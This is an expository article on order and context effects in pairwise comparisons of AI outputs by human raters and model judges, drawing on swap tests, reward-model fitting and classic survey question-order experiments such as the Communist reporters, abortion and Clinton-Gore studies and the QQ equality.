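# Order and context effects when people and models compare AI outputs

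## Comparing AI outputs in pairs and testing for order effects

Order effects are changes in answers caused only by the order in which questions, items or options appear. Survey researchers have measured them since the 1940s. Developers often test and train AI systems by asking a person or another AI system which of two outputs is better, such as two summaries of one article or two replies to the same request. In both cases, the verdict can depend on which output came first.

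### Who compares, and where the verdicts go

In a *pairwise comparison*, a person or a language model (a system that generates text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) judges which of two outputs is better. Some versions allow a tie. People who do this are called *raters*, and a model that does it is called a *model judge*.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces several of the screens that raters use to compare replies. In an early one from Anthropic, the rater chats with a model and picks one of two replies at the bottom of the page. ChatGPT has shown pairs of answers to ordinary users. Arena, a public website for comparing models, includes a button for a tie. On some screens, raters also mark how much better the winner is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no midpoint.

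A model judge works from a written prompt. The prompt for MT-Bench, an early test of chat models, contains the user's question and both answers, labelled A and B. The judge must give a short explanation and then a verdict (A, B, or C for a tie). The prompt also includes an instruction not to let the order of the answers influence the decision. Lambert puts the cost of a human judgment at a dollar or more and a model's at under a cent, which largely explains why model judges are so common.

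Pairwise comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. But they only show which answer is better, and both may be wrong.

Some leaderboards use these verdicts to rank models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes two that rely on model judges. In AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each candidate model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from one fixed older version of GPT-4. The candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Arena-Hard works in much the same way, with 500 prompts and a different fixed baseline.

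The other big use is training. Developers collect many pairs, mark one output in each as "chosen" and the other as "rejected", and fit a *reward model*, which gives any single output a score. The usual basis is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that output i beats output j depends only on the difference between their scores, r:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An output that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over the chosen outputs. Developers then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

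That formula does not include which output came first, so when a judge picks an output because of its position, the fitting procedure counts the verdict as evidence of quality. If the order is random, some of these errors favor each system, and they mostly make real differences harder to detect. If one system's outputs always come first, that system can score higher than the quality of its outputs justifies.

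### Split ballots and swap tests

*Position bias* is a tendency to choose the option in a given place, whatever it contains. *Primacy* is an advantage for the option that comes first, and *recency* is an advantage for the one that comes last. Other parts of the context, besides the order of the two outputs, can also change the verdict.

Items a rater saw earlier can also affect their judgment. Someone who has just read five sloppy answers may rate the sixth too generously. This is a *context effect*, a change in judgment caused by surrounding material. The influence of one judged item on the next is called *carryover*. It can pull a later judgment towards what came before (*assimilation*) or push it away (*contrast*). A model judge that receives each pair in a fresh prompt has no earlier pairs to influence it, unless the evaluator includes some.

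Asking "Which is more helpful?" instead of "Which is better?" may also change which output wins, and so may allowing ties. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a review of survey research by Kalton and Schuman (1982), separately discusses the order of alternatives, the form of the question and the effect of neighbouring questions. Evaluators also need to vary these separately, because if they swap the outputs and reword the question at the same time, they cannot tell which change affected the verdict.

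Survey researchers test all of these with the *split-ballot experiment*, in which random parts of a sample receive different versions of a questionnaire. Pew Research Center's *‘Good jobs’ vs. ‘jobs’* describes one from January 2019, when Pew asked half of its respondents about the availability of "jobs" in their area and the other half about "good jobs". In the first half, 60% said plenty of jobs were available, compared with 48% in the second half who said plenty of good jobs were.

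Because chance decides who gets which version, the two halves should be similar in age, politics and everything else, apart from accidental differences whose likely size a statistician can calculate. If the gap between the halves is well beyond that size, the version caused it.

The same reasoning works for AI outputs. Suppose 1,000 raters compare outputs X and Y, and a random 500 of them see X first. X wins 58% of the votes in that group and 50% in the group that sees Y first. The standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the 8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Because raters were assigned at random, order is the natural explanation. If the morning shift had seen X first and the evening shift Y first, the gap might only reflect differences between the raters on each shift.

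Kalton and Schuman stress that a split ballot usually cannot show which version is best, because opinions have no outside record to check them against. The experiment can only compare versions for consistency. Pollsters can partly avoid this problem with question order. Pew typically reports only the answers of respondents who received the question first, before another question could influence them. Pairs of outputs have no version free of order effects, because one output always has to come first.

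A model judge can be tested more directly with a *swap test*, in which the evaluator submits the pair with X first, submits it again with Y first, and compares the verdicts. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI answers, states that a stable judge should reverse its A and B verdicts after the swap and keep its ties. People are harder to test this way because a rater who sees the same pair twice may remember the first verdict and repeat it, which hides the order effect.

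A split ballot shows only the net shift between groups. If order pushes some raters towards the first output and as many others towards the second, the shifts cancel and the experiment detects no order effect. By contrast, a swap test gives a result for every pair. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) sorts these results by what the judge chose: the same output twice (consistent), the first slot twice (primacy) or the second slot twice (recency). A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer output will choose the same output in both orders, whether or not it is better.

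### Flips, leans and noise

Two numbers summarise a swap test. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the order changes. The *first-position share* is the share of all judgments that go to the output in the first slot. Take 100 pairs, each in both orders, which makes 200 judgments, and two imaginary judges with no ties:

| | Same winner in both orders | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Flip rate | First-position share |
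|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning judge | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40% | 60% |
| Balanced judge | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40% | 50% |

When the same output wins in both orders, it wins once from each slot, so the 60 consistent pairs give the first slot 60 wins. The leaning judge adds 60 more from the 30 pairs that went to the first slot twice, for 120 out of 200. The balanced judge adds 40 from 20 such pairs, for 100 out of 200. In general, if F is the fraction of pairs that go to the first slot twice and S is the fraction that go to the second slot twice, the flip rate is F + S and the first-position share is ½ + (F − S)/2. An even split between the slots therefore doesn't show that a judge is consistent. The balanced judge chooses each slot equally often, but its winner depends on the run or the order in 40% of pairs.

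Real judges' flip rates can also stay nearly the same while their position bias changes. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, tested a commercial model called JEV on pairs of answers that people had given to survey questions. Its flip rates in two studies were almost identical (8.8% and 8.5%), but it leaned towards the second answer by about 3.6 percentage points in one study and had almost no lean in the other. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reports a larger contrast on multiple-choice questions. Changing how a Llama model was prompted barely changed its flip rate (54.7% and 53.3%), but lowered a measure of how unevenly it performed across answer positions from 5.56 to 0.81.

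If every pair appears in only one order, the first-position share may reflect quality as well as position bias, because the better outputs may happen to come first. The flip rate depends on how ties are counted. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts strict reversals, where the winner changes, separately from pairs that tie in exactly one order. If 20 pairs in 100 reverse and another 15 tie in only one order, the flip rate is 20% if only reversals count and 35% if those ties count too.

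A larger difficulty is that a verdict may change for reasons other than order. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different verdict the next time. *Repetition stability* measures agreement when the same prompt is repeated. Shi and colleagues compute it by running each prompt several times, taking the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and averaging over prompts. A prompt with verdicts of A, A and B scores two thirds. Ayyagari found that verdicts changed between identical runs even with the model's "temperature" set to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness. The rates ranged from 0.13% for the most stable judge to nearly 10% for the least stable.

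*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses "flip rate" to mean the share of repeated trials that depart from the majority verdict, which is different from the flip rate of a swap test. It reports an average of 13.6% for two OpenAI models over 50 trials per question. This figure is not a clean measure of noise, because the trials also randomised which answer came first.

Noise can easily look like an order effect. If a judge has no position bias and picks its preferred output with probability p each time, in either order, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18% at p = 0.9 and 40% at p = 0.72. Half of these disagreements favour the first slot and half the second, so at p = 0.72 the results match those of the balanced judge in the table. We therefore cannot tell from the swap test alone whether that judge is just noisy or has strong position biases that point in opposite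 directions on different pairs, such as towards the first slot for code and the second for poems.

Independent noise alone cannot produce a flip rate above 50%. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p in each order, independently, its verdict flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half, as *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) points out. A judge that ignores content and picks the first slot with probability q flips on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, which is never below one half. One judge in that paper, from Google's Gemma 2 family, flipped on 78.8% of pairs, which would fit a judge that picked the first slot about 88% of the time.

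Below 50%, the evaluator needs repeats. Let a be the probability that the judge picks the first slot in one order, and b the probability that it picks the first slot in the other. With independent runs and no ties, two runs in different orders disagree about the winner with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Two runs in the same order disagree, averaging over the two orders, with probability a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). Subtract, and what remains is

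(a + b − 1)²

Without position bias, an output that wins with probability a from the first slot also wins with probability a from the second, so a + b = 1 and the excess is zero. Any position bias makes the excess positive. Opposite biases on different pairs can cancel in the first-position share, but because of the square, they do not cancel in the average excess over pairs.

A test for order effects has to compare how often answers change between two runs in the same order with how often they change between two runs in different orders. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) does this for three closed models on multiple-choice questions. For two of them, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the question unchanged, and for the third somewhat more often, so counting every change after a reordering as an order effect would have badly overstated their sensitivity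 to order. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) found a large order effect in a group of base models (models without chat training), also on multiple-choice questions. Re-running changed at most 4.2% of their choices, while swapping the options changed 38% to 73%. Order had a much smaller effect on Denney and DiGiuseppe's model, where the winner changed 1.4% of the time across 493 identical requests and 8.8% of the time after a swap.

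## How an earlier question changes a later answer in surveys

Most of the evidence on order effects in people comes from opinion surveys. Respondents judge politicians, laws or their own lives rather than AI outputs, but like raters they answer in sequence, and each judgement can affect the next. In a typical split-ballot experiment, researchers swap two neighbouring questions for some respondents. Some answers move towards the earlier answer (assimilation) and others move away from it (contrast), and it is hard to predict which will happen.

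### Fairness between rivals

In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist news reporters and let them send reports home. The share who said yes was 37% when this question came first and 73% when it followed a question about whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Hyman and Sheatsley published the experiment in 1950, and it became a standard example of an order effect.

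The usual explanation is the *norm of evenhandedness*. Most Americans wanted Russia to admit their own reporters, and once they had said so, it seemed unfair to refuse Russian reporters the same right. Smith's counts in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, from a version of the experiment that Schuman and Presser ran in 1980, show that 57% would admit Communist reporters when that question came first and 76% when it came second. This 19-point rise is about half the rise of 1948. The norm can also lower support. In the 1980 experiment, support for admitting American reporters fell from 83% to 66% when the Communist question came first. (Smith's table swaps the labels for the two orders, so these figures follow Smith's text, which fits the counts.)

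Gallup had found a similar effect in both directions in 1947, when it asked whether labor unions and businesses should be free to spend money on election campaigns. Support for business spending rose from 13.3% to 23.6% when the question followed the one about unions. Support for union spending fell from 23.2% to 16.3% when that question came second. Within each half of the sample, support for the two was similar, at 23.2% for unions and 23.6% for businesses when unions came first, and 16.3% for unions and 13.3% for businesses when businesses came first.

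Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, repeated the union and business questions in a study of 25,640 respondents in 12 countries. They argue that the norm of evenhandedness changes answers only if people accept it, favour one side, and do not think of fairness until the other side comes up. The requirement that people favour one side is the easiest to test, because it implies the effect should disappear in some countries and reverse in others.

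The effect of question order mostly varied with which side people favoured. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, people favoured unions, and support for business spending was 4 to 6 points higher when the union question came first. In Denmark and Taiwan, people favoured businesses, and support for union spending was about 5 points higher when the business question came first. In Norway, Sweden and two German samples, people did not significantly favour either side, and question order made no significant difference.

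A simpler explanation is that some people just repeat their previous answer, which would produce much the same pattern. The less popular side would gain support when it came second, and order would make no difference when both sides were equally popular. Under both explanations, the more popular side should also lose support when it comes second, but this happened only in the United States and Canada. Iceland's results fit neither explanation. Icelanders favoured businesses, but their support for union spending stayed at about 4% in both orders, and support for business spending rose from 8.6% to 12.9% after the union question, when it should have fallen.

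Stark and colleagues also found little support for the idea that question order affects answers only if people don't think of fairness too early. Earlier researchers had reasoned that educated respondents would think of fairness at once, so order should affect them less. In 44 tests of whether education changed the order effect, Stark and colleagues got two significant results, about as many as expected by chance.

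A 2014 project by Klein and colleagues ran the reporter experiment in 36 samples, usually with North Korea in place of the Communist countries. The effect was clear in the pooled data but significant in only 36% of the samples. Stark and colleagues point out that 28 of the samples had fewer than 150 people. With 75 people in each order, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so a 10-point effect would usually not be significant. Larger experiments can also find no effect, as when Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, swapped two questions on political solidarity with Germany and with Europe in a German online panel of 874 people.

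### Abortion: subtraction or contrast

In a 1979 survey of Americans, 60.7% supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children when they were asked about that case first. Support fell 12.6 points, to 48.1%, when the question followed one about abortion where there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. The order made little difference to support in the birth-defect case, which was 83% or 84% whichever question came first. Evenhandedness cannot explain the drop, because a person who had just approved of one abortion and wanted to be consistent would be more likely to approve of the other.

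Schuman and Presser, who reported the experiment, favoured an explanation called *subtraction*. A married woman might want no more children for many reasons, including the risk of a birth defect. But people who have just answered a question about birth defects assume the interviewer would not ask the same thing twice, so they leave that risk out when they consider the broader question. This makes the case for abortion less persuasive.

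Bishop, Oldendick and Tuchfarber (1985) checked this by asking people why they favoured or opposed abortion for the married woman. Nobody mentioned birth defects, so there seemed to be nothing to subtract. Smith also objects that subtraction should lower support only among people who accept a birth defect as a good reason for abortion, yet support fell by about 13 points both among them and among those who rejected it. But the evidence from those who rejected it is weak. In that group, 3 of 47 people supported abortion for the married woman after the birth-defect question, compared with 10 of 52 in the other order, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

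The main alternative explanation is contrast. Not wanting more children may look like a weaker reason for abortion next to a serious birth defect, just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. This would explain why answers shifted in both of Smith's groups, since even an opponent of abortion can see that one reason is stronger than the other. Smith also suggests that after hearing about one special circumstance, people may take the married-woman question to exclude every special circumstance, including those nobody has mentioned.

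The subtraction and contrast explanations apply only if people see a birth defect as the stronger reason for an abortion. Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in 14 samples. People saw a birth defect as the stronger reason in 11 of them, and support for abortion for the married woman fell in 10 of those 11. The drop was largest in a German sample, at 20.8 points. In one of the two American samples it was 5.5 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

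The exception was Japan, where order made no significant difference even though people saw a very large gap between the two reasons. The survey's wording and method, rather than culture, may explain this. The Japanese translation asked whether an abortion would be "OK" instead of whether it should be legal, and Japan was the only country where interviewers collected every answer face to face.

The theory fits the results from Denmark, Norway and Sweden less well. People there supported abortion about equally in both cases, so neither explanation predicts an effect. Support for the married woman still fell after the birth-defect question, by 3.4 points in Sweden, 9.9 in Denmark and 10.7 in Norway. Stark and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no answer may be too coarse to show which reason people found stronger. But across all the samples, the gap between the two reasons had almost no correlation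 with the size of the order effect (0.07), so the abortion effect still has no good explanation, although it is easy to reproduce.

Question order changed the overall level of support much more than it changed the differences between countries. For each of the four questions, Stark and colleagues correlated countries' results when the question came first with their results when it came second, and the correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. A researcher who only wanted to rank the countries would have reached nearly the same ranking with either order, as long as every country used the same one.

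### Politicians, marriages and the state of the country

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was "honest and trustworthy", and the same about Al Gore. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) analyses the results, which Moore published in 2002. Among respondents asked about each man first, 50% called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest. Among those asked about him second, the figures were 57% and 60%. The gap between the two men shrank from 18 points to 3, an effect called assimilation.

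Two years earlier, the same question about two leading Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, had produced contrast. Among people who answered yes or no, Gingrich's rating fell from 48% to 41% when the question about him came second, while Dole's rose from 69% to 71% when the question about him came second. The gap widened from 21 points to 31. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Clinton and Gore. Chance alone would produce a shift as large as Gingrich's about one time in twenty, and could easily produce a shift as large as Dole's.

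Schwarz and Bless (1992) proposed the *inclusion/exclusion model* to explain when to expect assimilation and when to expect contrast. In this model, people build a mental picture of whatever they are judging. If they include something that an earlier question brought to mind, their judgment moves towards it (assimilation). If they exclude it, they may use it as a standard of comparison, and then their judgment moves away from it (contrast). In one experiment, thinking about a politician caught up in a scandal lowered people's trust in politicians in general but raised their trust in other individual politicians. The disgraced politician belongs to the group "politicians in general" but is not part of any other politician.

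The model can explain both Gallup results only with an added assumption, perhaps that people thought of a president and vice president as a team but of Gingrich and Dole as separate individuals. However, the two politicians in each pair belonged to the same party, and it would have been easy to find a reason for the opposite results too.

Questions about a part and a whole give the model a better test, because people normally include the part when judging the whole unless they have a reason to leave it out. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) asked people how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole. The two answers correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the marriage question came first, as if people who had just thought about their marriage used it to judge their life. The correlation fell to 0.18 when the marriage question still came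 first but a one-sentence introduction presented the two questions together, as two areas of well-being. People apparently then excluded their marriage from the life question because they had already covered it.

Other surveys also show that a question about a part can change the answer to a later question about the whole. According to *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 78% of respondents in a December 2008 poll said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the United States, but the figure was 88% when the question came right after one about how George W. Bush was handling the presidency. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a telephone experiment with about 1,700 adults in Oregon and Idaho, whose answers about their state's economy changed when a similar question about their local economy came first.

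The direction of a part–whole effect can differ between surveys that look alike. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, more people called themselves very happy in general if they had just rated their marriage. Schuman and Presser had found the opposite in a similar experiment.

### How often order matters by accident

The experiments so far used pairs of questions that researchers expected to interact. To find out how often order matters among questions not chosen for that reason, Schuman and Presser went back to a 1971 survey of Detroit. Several experiments in the survey had incidentally changed what came before 113 other questions about attitudes. Answers to eight of the 113 differed significantly between versions, when chance alone would produce about six. After looking at each, Schuman and Presser judged that three of the differences were probably real.

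Smith did a larger search for order effects in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey* (1988, revised 1990). The survey had three versions with different question orders in 1988 and 1989, and Smith compared 502 variables across the versions in the first year and 442 in the second. After Smith adjusted for how the survey drew its sample, about 3% differed significantly. That is below the 5% expected by chance, so the total is no evidence of order effects.

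Smith therefore examined each candidate, checking whether the difference went the same way in both years and in surveys back to 1982, and whether the preceding questions could plausibly have caused it. Eleven or twelve passed. For example, people expressed less trust in others after questions about crime control than after questions about work and how exciting they found life. Deciding what counts as a plausible cause takes judgment, but a chance difference is unlikely to go the same way year after year.

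Smith estimated from the Detroit survey and the 1988 data that an unplanned effect occurs about once in every 40 to 60 questions. The true rate is probably higher, because both surveys kept questions on the same topic together in a fixed order, and those are the questions most likely to affect each other. A rater who compares AI outputs makes one closely related judgment after another, so the low rate for a questionnaire on mixed topics is weak evidence about the rate in that kind of work.

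Some effects also fade quickly. Smith found three cases in which earlier questions changed answers to only the first item in a series. In one, statements about feeling alienated from society lowered people's confidence in the first institution on a list of 13, but had no significant effect on their confidence in the other 12.

### Effects that depend on the first answer

An earlier question may affect a later answer because it brings up a topic or because of how the person answered it. If the effect varies with that earlier answer, it is a *conditional order effect*. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, complained that nobody had tested for these effects before Schuman and Presser. In the later chapter, Smith examined ten experiments and found that in six, the effect occurred only among people who gave certain answers to the other question. In two more, it was stronger among them.

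Three of the ten show the pattern clearly. The last two columns give the share of people who gave the answer on the left:

| Answer | Reply to the other question | When it came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a great deal of confidence in major companies | Agrees that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer | 22.6% | 11.9% |
| | Disagrees | 39.2% | 38.9% |
| Favours national service for men | Favours it for women | 98.3% | 98.9% |
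| | Opposes it for women | 39.0% | 28.4% |
| Would admit American reporters | Would admit Communist reporters | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| | Would not | 40.0% | 21.6% |

Confidence in companies halved among people who heard the statement that the rich get richer and agreed with it. Hearing the statement made no difference to people who disagreed, so the topic alone was not enough to cause the effect.

The figures for reporters are harder to interpret, because order also changed who ended up in each row. When the question about Communist reporters came first, 74 people refused to admit them, but only 40 did when it came second. Those 40 were probably firmer opponents, since they refused even though most people in their half had just said Russia should admit American reporters. The survey assigned question order at random, but people's own answers put them in these two groups, so comparing the groups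 is no longer a proper experiment. The example about companies has less of this problem, since nearly the same number of people agreed with the statement in each order (528 and 541).

An earlier question can also shift different groups' answers in opposite directions. Smith divided people into seven levels of alienation and looked again at their confidence in companies. When the alienation questions came first, confidence rose from 40% to 51.5% among the least alienated, but fell from 33% to 10% in the middle group and from 12% to 6% among the most alienated. The groups are small, with 40 to 110 people in each question order, so the exact figures are unreliable. But opposite shifts partly cancel in the whole-sample average, so a small average effect can hide larger changes in many people's answers.

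Smith suspected that the middle group contained many people without firm opinions, who would be easier to sway. The evidence was mixed. In a similar experiment on taxes and government spending, people in the middle were less likely to vote than others, but Smith found no such difference in the alienation data.

Researchers disagree about how common conditional effects are. Smith analysed four Chicago experiments on welfare spending and aid to rebels in Nicaragua, and calculated that preceding statements typically had about twice as much effect on people who agreed with them. Tourangeau and colleagues had analysed the same experiments and generally reported no such difference.

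### The QQ equality

Although order effects are hard to predict, Wang and Busemeyer found a regularity in them. Suppose that half of a sample answers question A and then question B, and the other half answers B and then A. The *QQ equality* (for "quantum question") holds when the probability that a person's two answers disagree is the same in both orders:

P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A)

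In the Clinton–Gore poll, leaving out people who did not answer yes or no, the proportions were:

| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Only Clinton honest | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| Only Gore honest | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| Neither honest | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

The two middle rows cover respondents who called one man honest but not the other. Their combined share was 0.221 with Clinton first and 0.225 with Gore first, a difference far smaller than the standard error of about 0.028 for samples of this size. In the other two rows, hearing about Gore first raised the share who called both men honest by about 7 points and lowered the share who called neither honest by about the same amount.

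Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that borrows its rules of probability from quantum mechanics but does not require the brain to be a quantum computer. The model represents a person's belief as an arrow of length one, and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's direction. Once the person has answered, the arrow points in the direction of the answer they gave, so they answer the next question from a changed belief.

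In their simplest illustration, the directions for "Clinton is honest" and "Gore is honest" are 45 degrees apart. Whatever a person answers first, the arrow then lies at 45 degrees to both answers to the next question, so the two answers disagree half the time in either order. The equality also holds when an answer corresponds to a plane or a larger space. Let P be the operation that projects the arrow onto "yes to A", and Q the one that projects it onto "yes to B". With A first, the following expression determines the probability of disagreement:

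P(1 − Q)P + (1 − P)Q(1 − P) = P + Q − PQ − QP

Swapping P and Q leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the probability is the same when question B is asked first. The prediction has no parameters that can be adjusted to fit the data.

In 2014, Wang, Solloway, Shiffrin and Busemeyer tested the equality on 70 national surveys, and the results supported it. The equality requires that if one question order increases the number of people who say yes to A and no to B, it reduces the number who say no to A and yes to B by the same amount. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report in *Quantum Cognition* that the two changes correlated at −0.82 across the surveys, where a perfect match would give −1.

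The surveys were less varied than their number suggests, because more than half used one of two pairs of questions. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) lists the questions. In 26 surveys, one question was about the president's performance and the other about satisfaction with the country. Another 15 asked about Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress.

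One well-known experiment violates the equality. In 1999 Gallup asked whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. People gave different answers for the two men 34% of the time when asked about Rose first and 19% of the time when asked about Jackson first. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the equality should not apply because interviewers explained each player's offence just before asking about him, so the explanations as well as the first answer could change people's beliefs. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that each explanation could count as part of the question that followed it. There would then be two longer questions with nothing between them, and the equality should hold.

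Critics have mostly accepted the regularity and disputed what it reveals about how people think. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that a very simple process with no quantum mathematics also satisfies the equality. Suppose people repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer the next question as if it had come first. If a and b are the shares who say yes to A and B when each comes first, the two answers disagree with probability

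(1 − r)[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

This is the same in both orders because it is symmetric in a and b. But repetition is a poor explanation of the actual surveys. It can only pull the later answer towards the earlier one, so it cannot produce the contrast seen with Gingrich and Dole, where the equality also held (0.403 and 0.406). Repetition should also cause larger shifts when a and b are further apart, but Kang notes that the 2014 study found almost no such relationship.

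*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes more generally that the equality describes something that order does not change. Any model in which order has no effect will therefore satisfy it, including ordinary models based on classical probability. The equality is a demanding test only when the answers also show an order effect.

The simplest quantum model fails a stricter test. It represents each answer as a single direction, as in the illustration with Clinton and Gore, and predicts that people who say yes to the first question will say yes to the second as often as people who say no to the first say no to the second. In the half of the Gallup sample asked about Clinton first, 92% of those who called him honest also called Gore honest, but only 62% of those who called Clinton dishonest also called Gore dishonest. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested this and related predictions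 on the 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments. The model failed in 65 of the 72 cases, and the other seven showed no order effect to explain. More complex versions, which represent answers as planes or larger spaces, do not make these predictions.

If a person answers question A, then B, then A again, we would expect the same answer to A both times. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* shows that the standard quantum model cannot account for both this stability and order effects. Other quantum models relax the rules for how an answer changes a belief, but *Quantum-like modeling of the order effect in decision making* (2018) gives examples that violate the QQ equality. Survey results that violated the equality would therefore count against Wang and Busemeyer's model without ruling out every quantum model.

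## How earlier items, scores and examples change judgments of AI outputs

Human raters remember the whole session, so an output they saw an hour ago can affect a later judgment. Earlier material can affect a model judge only if it is in the prompt, and evaluators often put it there. They ask for verdicts on many items at once to save money, leave earlier scores in the prompt, or add worked examples to show the judge what they want.

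### Raters working through a list

The most direct evidence about people comes from machine translation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed an experiment in which online workers scored translations of news, in batches of 100, on a sliding 100-point scale. They predicted each score from the worker's score for the previous translation and the current translation's average score across workers, which they used as an estimate of its true quality. If workers judged each translation independently of the others, the previous score would not improve the prediction.

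Reliable workers showed a small assimilation effect: when their previous score was one standard deviation higher, their next score was 0.03 standard deviations higher. Among workers who had failed the quality checks, the next score was 0.19 standard deviations higher. For reliable workers, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still working out how to use the scale at the start.

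A simpler comparison gives a larger effect. Translations right after a low-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations below those right after a high-scoring one, whereas a coefficient of 0.03 would imply a gap of only about 0.07. One likely reason is that all the workers saw a batch in the same order. Any shift they shared is already part of the average score used to measure quality, so the regression doesn't capture it. The two groups also contain different translations, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

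Averaging over 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because workers who see the same order share the same bias. The bias hardly matters for ranking translation systems, since each system's outputs follow good and bad ones about equally often. It matters more for the scores of individual translations, which developers use to train automatic metrics. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the biases differ between workers and average out.

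The direction of the effect depends on the task. Mathur and colleagues also studied two yes-or-no tasks with ordinary text, in which workers decided whether one sentence followed from another or which of two events happened first. Workers tended to avoid repeating their last label. In the second task, workers who would otherwise have chosen a label half the time chose it only about 36% of the time if they had just used it. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one outcome the other is due. In a third task, rating the emotions in headlines, the better workers showed no significant effect.

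*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports a single annotator's impression of an effect resembling contrast. After scoring several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt they had started to look for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have.

None of this work tests whether a verdict on one pair of AI outputs changes the verdict on the next pair. The study with the closest setting is *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), in which 94 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies, as text or as audio, and scored every reply from 1 to 100. People got faster as they went on, but their average scores did not drift. This is evidence against a fatigue effect, but it does not rule out carryover, because raters could be too generous after a bad pair and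 too harsh after a good one while the average stayed flat.

The material itself may also gradually change the rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing conversations could make raters favour replies that validate the user unconditionally, and that models could learn this preference. This is still a hypothesis. The paper proposes ways to look for signs of this effect in trained models, but according to the paper, only evidence from raters or a controlled experiment could show that the raters' state was the cause.

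### Two questions about the same text

Annotators often answer several questions about each text, and the first answer can affect the second. In 2022, Beck and colleagues asked people whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people found hate speech in 46.6% of the tweets when that question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both questions were on one screen. Order made much less difference to offensive language, which people found in 33.8% of tweets when that question came first, 35.4% when it came second, and 40.0% when both questions were on one screen.

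Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment to see whether such differences also appear in models trained on the labels. They randomly assigned 917 Americans to five layouts. In each layout, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
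| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

In three of the four comparisons between orders, people applied a label less often when they came to it second. The biggest drop, 4.6 points for offensive language, occurred when people went through all their tweets again. Kern and colleagues suspect that these people were tired by then. Tired people may be *satisficing*, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of weighing every option.

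Contrast may explain some of the results for hate speech. The fourth layout, in which people answered every hate-speech question before seeing any question about offensive language, produced the highest rate of hate-speech labels. In the second layout, the hate-speech question also came first for each tweet, but from the second tweet onwards people had just answered a question about offensive language for the previous tweet. Having the milder label in mind may have made them more reluctant to use the stronger one.

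The one-screen layout has no consistent effect. It gave the lowest rate of offensive language in this experiment and the highest in the one by Beck and colleagues.

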